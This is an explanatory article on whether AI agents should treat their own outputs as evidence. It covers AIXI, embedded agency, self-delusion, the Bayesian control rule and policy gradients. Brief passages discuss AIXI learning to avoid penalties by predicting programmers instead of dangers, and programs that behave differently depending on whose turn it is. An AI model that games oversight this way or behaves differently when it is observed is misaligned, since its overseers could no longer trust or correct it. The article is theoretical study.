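# Should an AI System Treat Its Own Outputs as Observations? Self-Modelling and the Separation of Action from Perception

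## What it means to merge an agent's actions with its observations

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings and receives information from them. A robot sends commands to its motors and receives camera images. A language-model agent sends text to users and commands to software tools, and receives their replies. Many agents contain a model, a component that assigns probabilities to what will come next. The designer can have the model take the agent's actions as given and predict only how the world responds, or treat the whole exchange as one stream of symbols and predict both the agent's actions and the world's responses.

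Most of the theory of agents uses the first arrangement. The second has become common in practice because developers train large language models to predict text regardless of who wrote it, and such a model still assigns probabilities to its own words when it acts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the second arrangement as the basis for a mathematical theory of agents that predict themselves. The choice matters because a model that predicts actions can also draw right or wrong conclusions from them.

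### The loop and its probabilities

At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ. The environment then returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward for how well the agent is doing. The alternating sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂… is the history. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the next action, or probabilities for the next action, based on the history.

Write hₜ for the history before step t. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over whole histories splits into two kinds of factor:

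P(a₁e₁ … aₙeₙ) = ∏ₜ P(aₜ | hₜ) × P(eₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

The action factor P(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the agent will take action aₜ after history hₜ. The percept factor P(eₜ | hₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the environment will then produce percept eₜ. A joint model includes both. Its action factors make up what Meulemans and colleagues call the self-model, and its percept factors make up the environment model.

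The usual arrangement has only an environment model, which takes the agent's actions as inputs from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mark this with a double bar: ν(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) is the probability that environment ν produces those percepts when the agent takes those actions. This differs from a joint distribution over actions and percepts. Suppose there is a single step with two possible actions (left and right) and two possible percepts. A joint model spreads a total probability of 1 over the four possible histories. An environment model spreads 1 over the two percepts that may follow "left" and another 1 over the two that may follow "right", so its four numbers add up to 2, and the probability of "left" can't be worked out from them. Dropping the action factors from a joint model gives an environment model, provided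 the joint model gives every action some probability. Constructing a joint model from an environment model also requires a policy, or a guess at one.

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) call the separated arrangement dualistic: the agent affects the world only through its actions, and the world contains no other information about the agent. They point out that this assumption is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, which explains why it is so widespread in AI research.

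### Four questions to ask of any system

"Treating outputs as observations" can mean several things, and a system may do some of them without the others. Four questions pull them apart:

1. Does the history record the system's own past outputs?
2. Does the model assign an output a probability before the system emits it?
3. Once the system has emitted the output, does that change the weights of hypotheses about the world?
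4. Does the system sample the output from its prediction, or choose it by maximising some score?

An old wall thermostat has a strip of metal that bends in the cold and closes a switch. It does not record, predict or update anything, and its choice follows a fixed rule, without sampling or maximising.

A classic chess program keeps track of its own moves, since the position on the board depends on them, but it assigns them no probability. It takes each legal move as an input, works through the likely replies and plays the move with the highest score. After moving a knight, it gets no new information about the opponent's plans until the opponent replies. Suppose the engineers add a component that estimates which move the program is likely to choose, to narrow the search. The program then predicts its own moves but still infers nothing about its opponent from them. If the engineers also remove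 the search and let the program draw its moves at random from those estimates, the fourth answer changes from maximising to sampling, and the other three stay the same.

A system that treats its outputs as evidence must also predict them, because Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, can update on an action only if each hypothesis gives that action a probability. But a system can predict its outputs without using them as evidence about the world. It can keep one set of hypotheses about its own habits and an independent set about its surroundings, so that an unexpected action changes only the probabilities in the first set.

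Past actions still matter if the answer to the third question is "no". A warm room is no surprise if the boiler has run for an hour, but it suggests good insulation if the boiler has been off all night. The record of the action determines how much evidence the percept provides, even when the action itself provides none.

### Reading the barometer and setting its needle

Suppose that one day in five is followed by a storm, and that a barometer's needle is low on 90% of the days before a storm and on 10% of other days. Someone who finds the needle low should raise the probability of a storm from 20% to about 69%. Someone who instead pushes the needle down to the same position should leave the probability at 20%. The push still has effects worth predicting, since the next person to walk past may see the low reading and take an umbrella.

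When we look at the needle, we condition on an event, which means we treat it as an observation and update our beliefs about both its causes and its effects. Pushing the needle is an intervention, which fixes the event from outside the model and changes only our predictions of its effects.

Everitt and colleagues put this into a formula by adding a hidden state s, some fact that the agent cannot see and that may influence both what it does and what it receives:

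P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a)

Conditioning on the action uses all three factors, and the probability of the hidden state becomes P(s | a). Intervening on it deletes the middle factor, which describes how the hidden state influences the action, so the hidden state's probability stays P(s). The deletion requires a causal diagram that shows which variables influence which, because a table of probabilities alone doesn't determine the result.

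For an agent that learns over many steps, the distinction comes down to when the weights move. An environment model revises the weight of each hypothesis once per step, when the percept arrives. A joint model does so twice, and the first revision comes as soon as the agent has acted. As Meulemans and colleagues write it, the weight w of a hypothesis λ about agent and world together changes like this:

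w(λ | hₜ, aₜ) = w(λ | hₜ) × λ(aₜ | hₜ) / ρ(aₜ | hₜ)

Here λ(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the hypothesis assigns to the action, and ρ(aₜ | hₜ) is the weighted average of that probability over all hypotheses. Intervening means skipping this step and updating only on the percept. If every hypothesis assigns the action the same probability, the ratio is 1, so the action carries no information and the weights stay the same. Otherwise, the hypotheses that assign it a higher-than-average probability gain weight.

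Suppose a thermostat has a joint model that gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that the house is draughty and that it is well insulated. The boiler comes on. If the model gives that event a probability of 0.6 in a draughty house and 0.2 in an insulated one, the average is 0.4, and the weight of "draughty" rises from 50% to 75%. That may well be a mistake. The thermostat switched the boiler on because the room was cold, and the model had already used the temperature reading to update the weights, so counting the switching as well counts the same cold room twice. If both hypotheses included the thermostat's actual rule, each would give the switching a probability of 1 after that reading, and the weights would stay equal. If the thermostat had instead acted on an internal coin flip that the model left out, there would be no evidence for the rise to 75%, an error called self-delusion. The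 fault in this example is the model's wrong account of how the action came about, and a joint model with the right account does no harm.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an agent comparing its options should intervene on its action or condition on it. Causal decision theorists favour intervening because they value an action by what it would cause. Evidential decision theorists favour conditioning because they value an action by what one should expect on learning that the agent took it.

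Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference between evidential and causal decision theory with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and also has unpleasant side effects. An agent handed a kitten would enjoy petting it, but people with the parasite pet kittens more often, so petting is evidence of infection. An agent following evidential decision theory would therefore not pet the kitten, while one following causal decision theory would, because petting does not cause the infection.

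The argument for intervening is that an action under the agent's own control should not change its beliefs about things the action cannot affect. The argument for conditioning is that if an action really is more likely in some hidden states than in others, it is evidence about those states, regardless of what causes what. The kitten example makes intervening look sensible. But the hidden state can also be someone's prediction of the agent's behavior, rather than a parasite. Employers try to predict whether their staff are trustworthy, and someone predicting an AI system may be able to read its source code. The action and the prediction then both depend on that code, so they can be very strongly correlated.

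### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The thermostat had two hypotheses, both supplied by hand. Theorists who wanted an ideal standard of prediction needed a set of hypotheses that would include any pattern a computer could generate. Ray Solomonoff's answer, now known as Solomonoff induction, is to use all computable hypotheses at once and to give the simpler ones more weight:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

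The sum runs over every hypothesis ν, where ν(x) is the probability that ν gives to the sequence x, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. A hypothesis whose program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. Bayes' rule then updates the weights as data arrive. If the process that generates the data is among the hypotheses (a condition known as a grain of truth), the total prediction error stays below a bound that is smaller when that process has a larger starting weight. The mixture therefore learns simple worlds quickly.

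Solomonoff induction only watches. In 2000 Marcus Hutter turned it into an agent, AIXI. On paper the step is small. As *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) explains for mixtures of environment models in general, each prediction may now also depend on the agent's earlier actions. AIXI therefore takes the same kind of mixture over environments, with percepts to the left of the double bar and actions to the right, and plans ahead to a final step m:

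aₜ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

Each "max" picks an action and each "Σ" averages over the percepts that might follow it. AIXI considers every possible future, weights the total reward in each by that future's probability under the mixture, and takes the first action of the best plan. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes learning as eliminating environment programs that the history contradicts. AIXI is not computable, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that algorithms can approximate it and improve with more computing time.

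AIXI is similar to the classic chess program on the four questions. Its history includes its actions, but its model assigns them no probability, so they never count as evidence. It chooses actions by maximising expected reward.

### The player outside the game

The most common objection to AIXI concerns the double bar. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains it with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he never has to think about his own mind, because it is not part of any of the games. Emmy is playing real life. She is smaller than the world she is trying to predict and made of the same material, and no clean boundary separates her inputs and outputs from everything else. Her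 action is itself a fact about that world, which makes it hard to define what it would mean for her to have acted differently.

AIXI is an agent like Alexei. Its hypotheses are all computable environments and AIXI is not computable, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant worry that this idealisation defines rational action in terms of an agent much larger than its world, when every real agent is embedded, meaning that it is part of the world it has to model. They accept idealisation as a way to understand things, and their objection is not that AIXI would need too much computation to run.

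The best-known illustration comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Anvil Problem*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, quotes his claim that AIXI and a computable version of it would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". The trouble lies in the planning formula, which has a "max" at every step up to m, whatever percepts come in between. AIXI can learn that anvils crush things and predict that a camera under an anvil will stop sending pictures. But no term in the formula represents the possibility that its later actions will stop being the best ones because the machine that computed them has been destroyed.

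How much this matters in practice is less clear. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, considers the obvious remedy of lowering the reward whenever the machine gets near a cliff or lifts an anvil above itself. He argues that AIXI would learn to predict the programmers instead of the damage. It would find that penalties come when hands are near a button, and it would receive no penalty for dangers the programmers failed to foresee. AIXI can give some probability to its experience ending, because some of its hypotheses are programs that halt and produce no more percepts. But Bensinger doubts that these hypotheses would gain much weight in time, because adding an ending that nothing in the history suggests makes a program longer than one that carries on as before.

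Not all of Bensinger's readers were convinced. One, writing as itaibn0, imagined an AIXI that runs on machines in several cities and can observe what it loses when one of them stops working, and asked why it would then be careless with the rest. Bensinger conceded that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI could start without a concept of death and learn one from experience. *Anvil Problem* also mentions an argument that defining more carefully what AIXI does after actions it would not have chosen might remove the problem in practice.

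The suicidal anvil scenario is therefore a conjecture. The definition alone implies only that AIXI cannot represent its own choices as the product of machinery inside the world. Merging the action and percept streams, which Wyeth and Hutter call the most obvious idea, partly fixes this, since a single model lets the rules that generate the percepts explain the actions as well. But a joint model may predict an agent's next output well and contain nothing about circuits or anvils, and the AIXI variant that Wyeth and Hutter build around one joint model still chooses its actions by a computation outside its own hypotheses.

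## The prize-or-frog problem, where an agent learns from its own choice

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use a puzzle to show how a model that predicts an expert perfectly can go wrong as soon as it acts for itself. In a game with two closed boxes, one holds a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is plays many rounds and always opens the right box. Engineers fit a model to recordings of her play, then let it play in her place without telling it where the prize is.

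Let s be the box that holds the prize, a the box the player opens and e what the player finds. The model then has the three factors of the hidden-state formula from the barometer example:

- P(s) = 1/2 for each box.
- P(a | s) = 1 if a = s, and 0 otherwise, because the expert always opens the right box.
- P(e | s, a) gives the prize with certainty if a = s, and the frog with certainty otherwise.

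While the expert plays, the model works well. Before she moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once she opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(s = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

The model therefore predicts the prize with certainty before the lid is lifted, and that certainty is justified because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is.

The model now chooses a box by sampling from its own prediction, which amounts to a fair coin flip, and gets box 1. If it treats this choice as an event like any other, the calculation is the same as before and again gives probability 1 that the prize is in box 1. Had the coin picked box 2, the model would have assigned probability 1 to box 2. In this simplest form of self-delusion, the model predicts that it will get the prize whichever box it picks, although its real chance is 1/2.

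Intervening replaces the expert's factor with the rule that really produced the choice, which picks each box with probability 1/2 wherever the prize is:

P(s = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2

The "do" marks an action set from outside the model. The predicted chance of a prize is then 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, which is correct.

The difference persists after the box is open. Up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the two updates are

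Conditioning: P(s | a, e) ∝ P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a)

Intervening: P(s | do(a), e) ∝ P(s) × P(e | s, a)

Conditioning differs from intervening only in including the factor P(a | s). Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds the frog. Intervening gives box 1 a score of zero and box 2 a score of 1/2, so the model infers that the prize is in box 2. Conditioning gives both boxes a score of zero, box 1 because it held the frog and box 2 because an expert would never have opened box 1 if the prize were in box 2. Bayes' rule then gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the model can't learn from finding the frog.

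P(a | s) accurately describes the expert's choices, but not those of the model playing alone. The expert's choices depended on the location of the prize because she knew it. The model copies her behaviour without that knowledge, so when it conditions on its own choice, it treats the choice as if it had been made by someone who knew where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn only from the effects of its actions, not from the actions themselves.

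### When conditioning does no harm

If someone tells the model where the prize is before it chooses, the delusion disappears. The model has already conditioned on s, so its own choice adds no information about s, and P(e | s, a) is the same whether the action is observed or set. The error also shrinks when the hidden fact can be inferred from observations. For example, a robot that can tell its task from its camera image is close to fully informed. Ortega and colleagues therefore expect the error to be small in many practical domains.

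Conditioning is also harmless if there is no confounder, meaning a hidden fact that influences both the action and the outcome. If the recorded player had opened boxes at random, P(a | s) would be 1/2 for both locations and would cancel. If her choice had depended only on whether she liked the colour of the box, the model might infer an unfounded colour preference of its own, but its predictions about prizes would be unaffected.

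Most control systems, including the chess program and AIXI, avoid the problem because their models contain no action probabilities. In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, Ortega and Braun (2008) ask why anyone should use interventions when nearly all adaptive control methods do well without them. They answer that a designer who picks the best policy by maximising has fixed it with probability 1, and that conditioning and intervening give the same result when the policy is fixed. The distinction matters once actions are random variables in the model, as in any system that learns to act by predicting what experts do.

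The correction depends on knowing what causes what. Imagine a magician who waits until the player has chosen and then slips the prize into the chosen box. A recording of his show would look exactly like a recording of the expert, with the prize in each box half the time and always in the box that was opened. But now the choice causes the location, so setting the action to box 1 puts the prize there, and P(s = 1 | do(a = 1)) is 1. Ortega and colleagues make this point by reversing one arrow in their causal diagram. More recordings would not help to tell the two causal stories apart. In their survey *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers often can't test such causal assumptions with the data at hand, and sometimes can't with any data.

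### The Bayesian control rule

A single choice leaves little room for learning. To show what happens over several steps, Ortega and Braun describe a statistician modelling a series of numbers. She observes the first number and updates her model, then draws a second number from the model itself. She shouldn't update on this second number, because it only reflects what she already believes. But if the source of the data then uses her number to produce a third, she needs the second number to interpret the third. The right calculation includes the probability of the third number given the second but leaves out the probability of the second. In terms of the four questions, she records her output but doesn't treat it as evidence.

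Ortega and Braun build an agent on this principle. For every environment the agent might face, the designer already has an expert that does well there. Each hypothesis λ therefore combines a prediction of how one environment responds with the policy of that environment's expert. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and has to behave as much like the right expert as possible. Ortega and Braun measure how far its behaviour is from the expert's by relative entropy, the average number of extra bits needed to encode a sequence when the code comes from the wrong predictor.

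For an agent that only watches, the predictor with the lowest average distance is the ordinary Bayesian mixture of all the experts. Applied without change to an agent that acts, the same criterion gives a mixture that revises its weights after every action as well as every percept, which is the deluded player of the box game. Ortega and Braun then calculate the distance again with past actions treated as interventions, and prove that exactly one agent minimises it. They call it the Bayesian control rule:

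P(aₜ) = Σ w(λ | hₜ) × λ(aₜ | hₜ)

w(λ | hₜ, aₜ, eₜ) ∝ w(λ | hₜ) × λ(eₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

In the first line, the agent samples its next action from the experts' policies, weighted by how plausible each hypothesis now is. In the second, only the percept changes the weights, and the action's probability λ(aₜ | hₜ) does not appear. Of the four questions, this rule and the deluded mixture differ only on evidence. Both record, predict and sample their actions, but only the deluded mixture also counts them as evidence.

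The rule is Thompson sampling, an old method for making decisions under uncertainty. A Thompson sampler draws one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current weight, and acts for one step as if that hypothesis were true. The first line of the rule gives the probability of each action, which is the sum, over all hypotheses, of the hypothesis's weight times the probability that its expert takes the action. On a slot machine with several levers, the agent counts the wins and losses for each lever, draws a plausible payout rate for each from the range that the counts allow, and pulls the lever with the highest draw. Levers it has rarely tried have wide ranges, so it still pulls them occasionally. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted Markov Decision Processes* (2010) calls this method probability matching, because the agent picks each action with roughly the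 probability it assigns to that action being right.

Ortega and colleagues test the difference on a machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert knows which lever is best but is a little careless, pulling it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An agent with a model of this expert starts by giving each lever a 20% chance of being the best. The table, calculated from these probabilities, shows how that chance changes for the lever the agent pulls first.

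| Probability that the pulled lever is the best | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
| After the pull, before the result | 60% | 20% |
| After the pull and no payout | 33% | 8% |
| After the pull and a payout | 82% | 43% |

In the third row, the most important one, an agent that conditions on its own pull is more confident in the lever after a failure than it was at the start. The expert pulls the best lever six times as often as any other lever, while a failure is a third as likely on the best lever as on any other, so a losing pull still doubles the odds that the lever is the best, relative to each other lever. Since greater confidence makes another pull more likely, the agent can end up repeatedly pulling a lever it first chose by chance.

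Ortega and colleagues print three runs of twenty pulls for each method. With conditioning, the agent settles on the best lever in one run, pulls a bad lever in nineteen of the twenty rounds in another, and spends fourteen rounds on a different bad lever in the third. With intervening, it tries several levers first in all three runs and ends up mostly pulling the best one. These runs are only illustrations. Under the stated model, no lever should ever have more than a 60% chance of being pulled, yet one run has eighteen identical pulls in a row, which should happen about once in ten thousand tries. The simulation may have used other settings, but the table doesn't depend on the simulation.

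Intervening removes the delusion, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the right expert. Ortega and Braun prove that it will, for a finite set of hypotheses, under two conditions. Boundedness requires the evidence for or against each hypothesis to stay within a fixed distance of its average, whichever experts the agent has imitated. Consistency requires that if two hypotheses make the same predictions while the right expert is in charge, they also prescribe the same actions. Suppose an agent has two maps that agree about a city's centre but differ about its suburbs. If the maps lead it to take different routes that both stay in the centre, no trip will show which map is right, and the agent may keep switching between the routes forever.

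### Training a network to intervene

A large neural network is a single function from a history to the probabilities of the next symbol, so it has no list of hypotheses with an action factor to cross out. Ortega and colleagues therefore put the correction into the training procedure. In each round of the box game, the trainer hides a prize and tells the expert, but not the network, where it is. The network assigns a probability to each box the expert might open and samples its own choice from these probabilities. The game responds to that choice, which also goes into the network's memory. The expert then says which box she would have opened, and the less probability the network gave that box, the larger its penalty. The trainer uses her answer only to compute the penalty, then discards it.

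This is the counterfactual signal, because it scores the network against an action that never enters the history. The signal for observations is factual, because the network predicts what will come out of the box and the penalty depends on what actually comes out.

Counting rounds shows why this works. In a thousand training rounds where the network opens box 1, the prize is there about five hundred times, because the network chose without knowing where it was. The prediction with the lowest penalty is therefore 1/2. In a thousand recordings where the expert opens box 1, the prize is there every time, so a network trained on them learns to predict it with certainty. The network and the penalty can be the same in both cases, but the actions come from different sources. Ortega and colleagues prove the general result. The network's own action probabilities are the same for every value of the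 hidden fact, so they cancel when we calculate how often each value occurs after a given history, leaving the interventional posterior.

In DAgger, an established method of imitation learning, an expert also says what she would do in situations the learner has got itself into, but the purpose is different. DAgger addresses the problem that a learner's mistakes take it into situations the expert's recordings don't cover. That problem fades as the learner improves, while the bias from a hidden fact persists no matter how good the network is or how much data it has.

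This method requires an expert who knows the hidden fact and is available throughout training. Recordings alone are not enough. If the network's first action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording shows what followed a different action. Finding another recording that begins with the network's action doesn't solve the problem, since the expert may have taken that action because the hidden fact was different. Even a collection containing every possible sequence would have this fault. Ortega and colleagues leave this problem open and say that the learner would need hypotheses about what the hidden facts might be.

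Training also has to cover more histories. Three binary symbols can form eight histories, but there are 64 if each symbol may have been either observed or chosen by the network. The right prediction can differ between two histories with the same symbols, depending on which symbols the network chose. This matters in a dialogue, where either party may write any word. The brain may distinguish the effects of its own actions from outside events by sending its sensory areas a copy of each motor command, which is one proposed reason why people can't tickle themselves.

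### A universal imitator

The Bayesian control rule requires a designer to work out a good expert for every environment in advance. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) removes this requirement by combining the rule with Solomonoff induction. The resulting agent is a counterpart to AIXI with no built-in reward to maximise.

The agent and the world write to a single stream of symbols, which could be zeros and ones. The symbols themselves aren't marked as actions or observations. A separate rule, the gate, determines whether the agent or the world writes each symbol. The gate can depend on everything written so far, but not on later symbols. Each unbroken run of symbols from one writer is a block. The agent's blocks are its actions, and the world's blocks are its observations, so an action can be one bit or a long call to a software tool.

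Each hypothesis is a program that gives probabilities for the next symbol, whether it comes from the agent or the world, and shorter programs start with more weight. A single program thus predicts both the agent's behaviour and the world's, with no division into a policy and an environment. The mixture of all these programs merges actions and observations about as thoroughly as possible.

The update again separates action from perception. When the world finishes a block, each program gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted that block, but the weights don't change when the agent finishes a block. While the agent is still writing, each new symbol depends on the ones it has just written in the same block, so that the block makes sense. This has the same effect as drawing one program at random and letting it write the whole block. The agent marks the block as an intervention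 only once it is complete, and from then on the block has no influence on the weights. Ortega presents this asymmetry as what turns a joint model of interactions into an agent with its own point of view.

Without the asymmetry, programs would gain weight for predicting the agent's own actions. Suppose two programs make identical predictions about how the world responds to anything the agent does, but differ about what the agent will do. If the agent's sampled actions counted as evidence, the program that predicted them better would gain weight, even though the agent had learned nothing about the world. The agent would then be more likely to act that way again.

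But refusing to count the agent's actions as evidence creates another problem. If the world's responses can't separate these two programs either, nothing can. The original control rule avoids this because it pairs every hypothesis with a suitable expert, so learning about the world determines how to act. A mixture of all programs has no such pairing, and it includes programs that predict the world very well but produce gibberish when it is the agent's turn.

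Ortega's solution is to have the world sometimes answer in the agent's place. In a stream of questions, a coin flip decides whether the world or the agent answers each one. If the world answers, its answer is an observation and counts as evidence. If the agent answers, its answer is not evidence, and the target for comparison is the answer the world would have given. The agent must not be able to tell who will answer until it has committed to a prediction. It therefore uses the same prediction in both cases, and what it learns from the world's answers carries over to its own.

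This protocol gives a guarantee about the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter, who also study a universal joint model, found it hard to get useful guarantees on the action sequence and treated it as if an adversary had chosen it. Ortega's guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- A single computable process μ produces everything the world writes, and it is among the agent's hypotheses.
- At each slot, the probability ρ that the agent writes is strictly between 0 and 1 and depends only on the history that the agent can see.
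- Given that history, the coin flip is independent of what the world would write in the slot.
- The result of the flip holds for the whole slot, and the agent gets infinitely many slots to fill.
- The odds ρ/(1 − ρ) never exceed some fixed number r.

Let Dₜ be the relative entropy between the world's probabilities for the answer and the agent's, at a slot that the agent fills. Then the expected total over all time is bounded:

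Σ E[Dₜ] ≤ r × C, where C = −ln w(μ)

Here w(μ) is the agent's initial weight on the true process. The proof goes roughly like this. The mixture includes μ with weight w(μ), so it gives everything the world writes at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. Its total shortfall in log probability against μ therefore never exceeds C. The answers the world reveals are part of what it writes, so the shortfall on those answers is also at most C. Because the coin flip doesn't depend on the answer, the slots the agent fills are no harder on average than the revealed ones, though there may be up to r of them for each revealed slot.

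Suppose the shortest program for μ is 100 bits long, so its weight is 2^(−100) and C is about 69. If the agent fills half the slots and each question has one right answer, the expected number of wrong answers in an infinite sequence is at most about 69. If it fills nine slots in ten, the limit rises to about 620. If the right answers are themselves random and the agent fills half the slots, the expected number of times its probabilities are off by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500. But a hundred bits is a very short program. For a million-bit program, the limit of 69 wrong answers would become close to 700,000, and the bound doesn't determine when they will occur or how bad they will be.

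Ortega uses the bound to show that the agent can learn any computable rule for responding to prompts, including the rule of working out the plan with the highest expected reward and following it. Reward maximisation is then one of many behaviours the agent might learn. His construction never stops introducing new questions, so the agent can't keep its total number of errors finite just by memorising old answers.

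The result depends mostly on the assumption about the coin flip, which can fail in two obvious ways. If the world answers the easy questions itself and leaves the difficult ones to the agent, the revealed answers are a biased sample. And if the agent can tell when it is its turn, programs that behave well when the world writes and badly when the agent writes become possible again. Chat systems generally mark every turn with its author, so this second failure would be easy to produce. Ortega states explicitly that the result does not guarantee high reward or safety, since the agent comes to imitate whatever the world would have written, good or bad. No computer can run this agent, and for every agent that a computer can run, there is a computable interaction that defeats it.

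### What the rule gives up

The control rule and the universal imitator both sample their actions, which lowers their success rate. Suppose an agent in the box game believes with 70% probability that the prize is in box 1. If it always opened box 1, it would win 70% of the time. If it instead samples its choice from its beliefs, it opens box 1 70% of the time and wins in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of rounds.

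A more serious weakness is that the agent doesn't look for information. If we add a third box containing a note with the prize's location, reading the note loses the player 0.1 points, while a prize is worth 1 point and a frog −1. A player who doesn't know where the prize is should read the note, and would finish with 0.9 points. The control rule never reads it, because each of its experts is designed for a known prize location and would only lose points by reading the note. The mixture therefore gives the note a probability of zero, and the agent opens one of the other two boxes at random, with an expected score of 0 points.

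Ortega and Braun found a milder form of this drawback in a simulation with ten levers, averaged over 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls. They compared their rule with Gittins indices, which score each lever partly by the value of what a pull would teach. The two methods performed about equally well by the end, but Gittins indices did far better early on. A simpler method that mostly pulled the lever with the best record so far got stuck, and chose the best lever only 60% of the time. Ortega and Braun argue that their rule needs no preparation, whereas computing the indices took several hours, and that active exploration improves only the early phase. That is a fair defence for a slot machine that an agent can play forever, but it is much less reassuring if the agent gets only one attempt or can't undo an early mistake.

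These drawbacks come from the answer to the fourth question, about how the agent chooses, not from refusing to treat actions as evidence. An agent with the same beliefs, still updated only on percepts, would read the note if it planned ahead to maximise its score.

Refusing to treat actions as evidence harms an agent only when an action carries information that the rest of the history lacks. Suppose the engineers wire the model's coin flip to a scale under the boxes, so that the model picks the box with the prize 90% of the time. The model knows about the wiring but never sees the scale's reading. After it picks box 1, the correct probability that the prize is there is 90%, but the control rule would leave it at 50%. Ortega and Braun say that making inferences from one's own actions is "logically inconsistent", but the box game doesn't support so strong a claim. As with the thermostat, a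 joint model that correctly described its own actions would have done no harm. The rule protects an agent that models its own behaviour wrongly, but it discards useful evidence when that model is right, as when an agent knows that an exact copy of itself is facing the same decision.

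## A two-armed bandit, and how credit for actions is assigned

The learners in the two-box game had an expert to copy, but an agent without an expert has only its own actions to learn from. A simple example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Arm L gives 1 point with probability 0.8, and arm R gives 1 point with probability 0.2. The agent doesn't know these probabilities and starts by pulling each arm half the time, for an average of 0.5 points per pull. The figures for this bandit are calculated from those probabilities and are not experimental results.

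### Learning one's own actions as ordinary data

A network that learns to predict adjusts its parameters to make whatever just happened more probable. It follows the gradient of the log-probability, the direction in which the logarithm of the event's probability rises fastest. Suppose the agent has a single parameter θ and pulls L with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that a larger θ makes L more likely. The gradients are then

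∇ log P(L) = 1 − p and ∇ log P(R) = −p

If the agent trains on recordings of someone who pulls L 90% of the time, its average step from p = 1/2 is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, and p climbs until it reaches 0.9. But if it trains on actions that it has sampled from its own prediction, L comes up with probability p, and the average step is

p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (−p) = 0

This holds for any number of actions and parameters, because Σ P(a) ∇ log P(a) = Σ ∇P(a), which is zero since the probabilities always add up to 1. The actions are sampled from the predicted distribution, so the prediction already describes the source of the data perfectly.

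The payouts don't appear in this calculation. The agent may learn from its percepts that L pays four times as often as R and still have no tendency to pull L more often, because learning to predict its actions doesn't teach it which actions it should take.

The average step is zero, but individual steps are not, so the policy drifts at random. For example, suppose a Bayesian agent models itself as having a fixed but unknown probability of pulling L, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at first. It samples each action from its current prediction and then updates on that action. After n pulls, k of them on L, it predicts L with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). If its first two pulls are both L, this probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and then to 3/4.

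Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red and one green ball, and after each draw the player returns the ball along with another of the same colour. The proportion of red balls always settles at some value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The bandit agent has a 1 in 11 chance of starting with ten pulls of L in a row, and the same chance of starting with ten pulls of R. If it chose by flipping a fair coin, each chance would be 1 in 1,024. Half of these agents end up preferring the worse arm, and the average across all of them is 0.5 points per pull, the same as if they had never learned anything.

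The agent could not learn from any record of its pulls that its self-model is wrong. The pulls have exactly the same probabilities as if someone had drawn a tendency at random before the first pull and the agent had followed it ever since, though in fact the updates created the tendency. The agent's beliefs about the arms remain sound because this self-model does not describe payouts, so the result is an arbitrary habit rather than a self-delusion.

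### Weighting actions by reward

The simplest remedy is to multiply each step by the reward that followed. The average step becomes

p × 0.8 × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0.2 × (−p) = 0.6 × p(1 − p)

This is 0.15 at the start and stays positive for as long as the agent still sometimes pulls R. It is also the slope of the agent's expected reward. To see why, write Q(a) for the average reward after action a:

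∇E[r] = Σ Q(a) ∇P(a) = Σ P(a) Q(a) ∇ log P(a) = E[r ∇ log P(a)]

The last expression is the policy gradient, and an agent can estimate it from its own actions and rewards without knowing Q. The basic algorithm that does this is called REINFORCE.

In longer tasks, the policy gradient treats actions and percepts differently. The logarithm of a history's probability is a sum of action terms and percept terms. The policy's parameters appear only in the action terms, because the world's response to a given action doesn't depend on how likely the agent was to take it. The percept terms therefore drop out of the gradient.

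If a designer applied the reward-weighted step to both actions and percepts, the model would change only after pulls that pay, and each change would make it predict payouts more strongly. Its forecast for both arms would therefore rise towards certainty of a payout. Percepts need the ordinary prediction step and actions need the reward-weighted one. The same distinction matters when choosing which tokens to train a language-model agent on.

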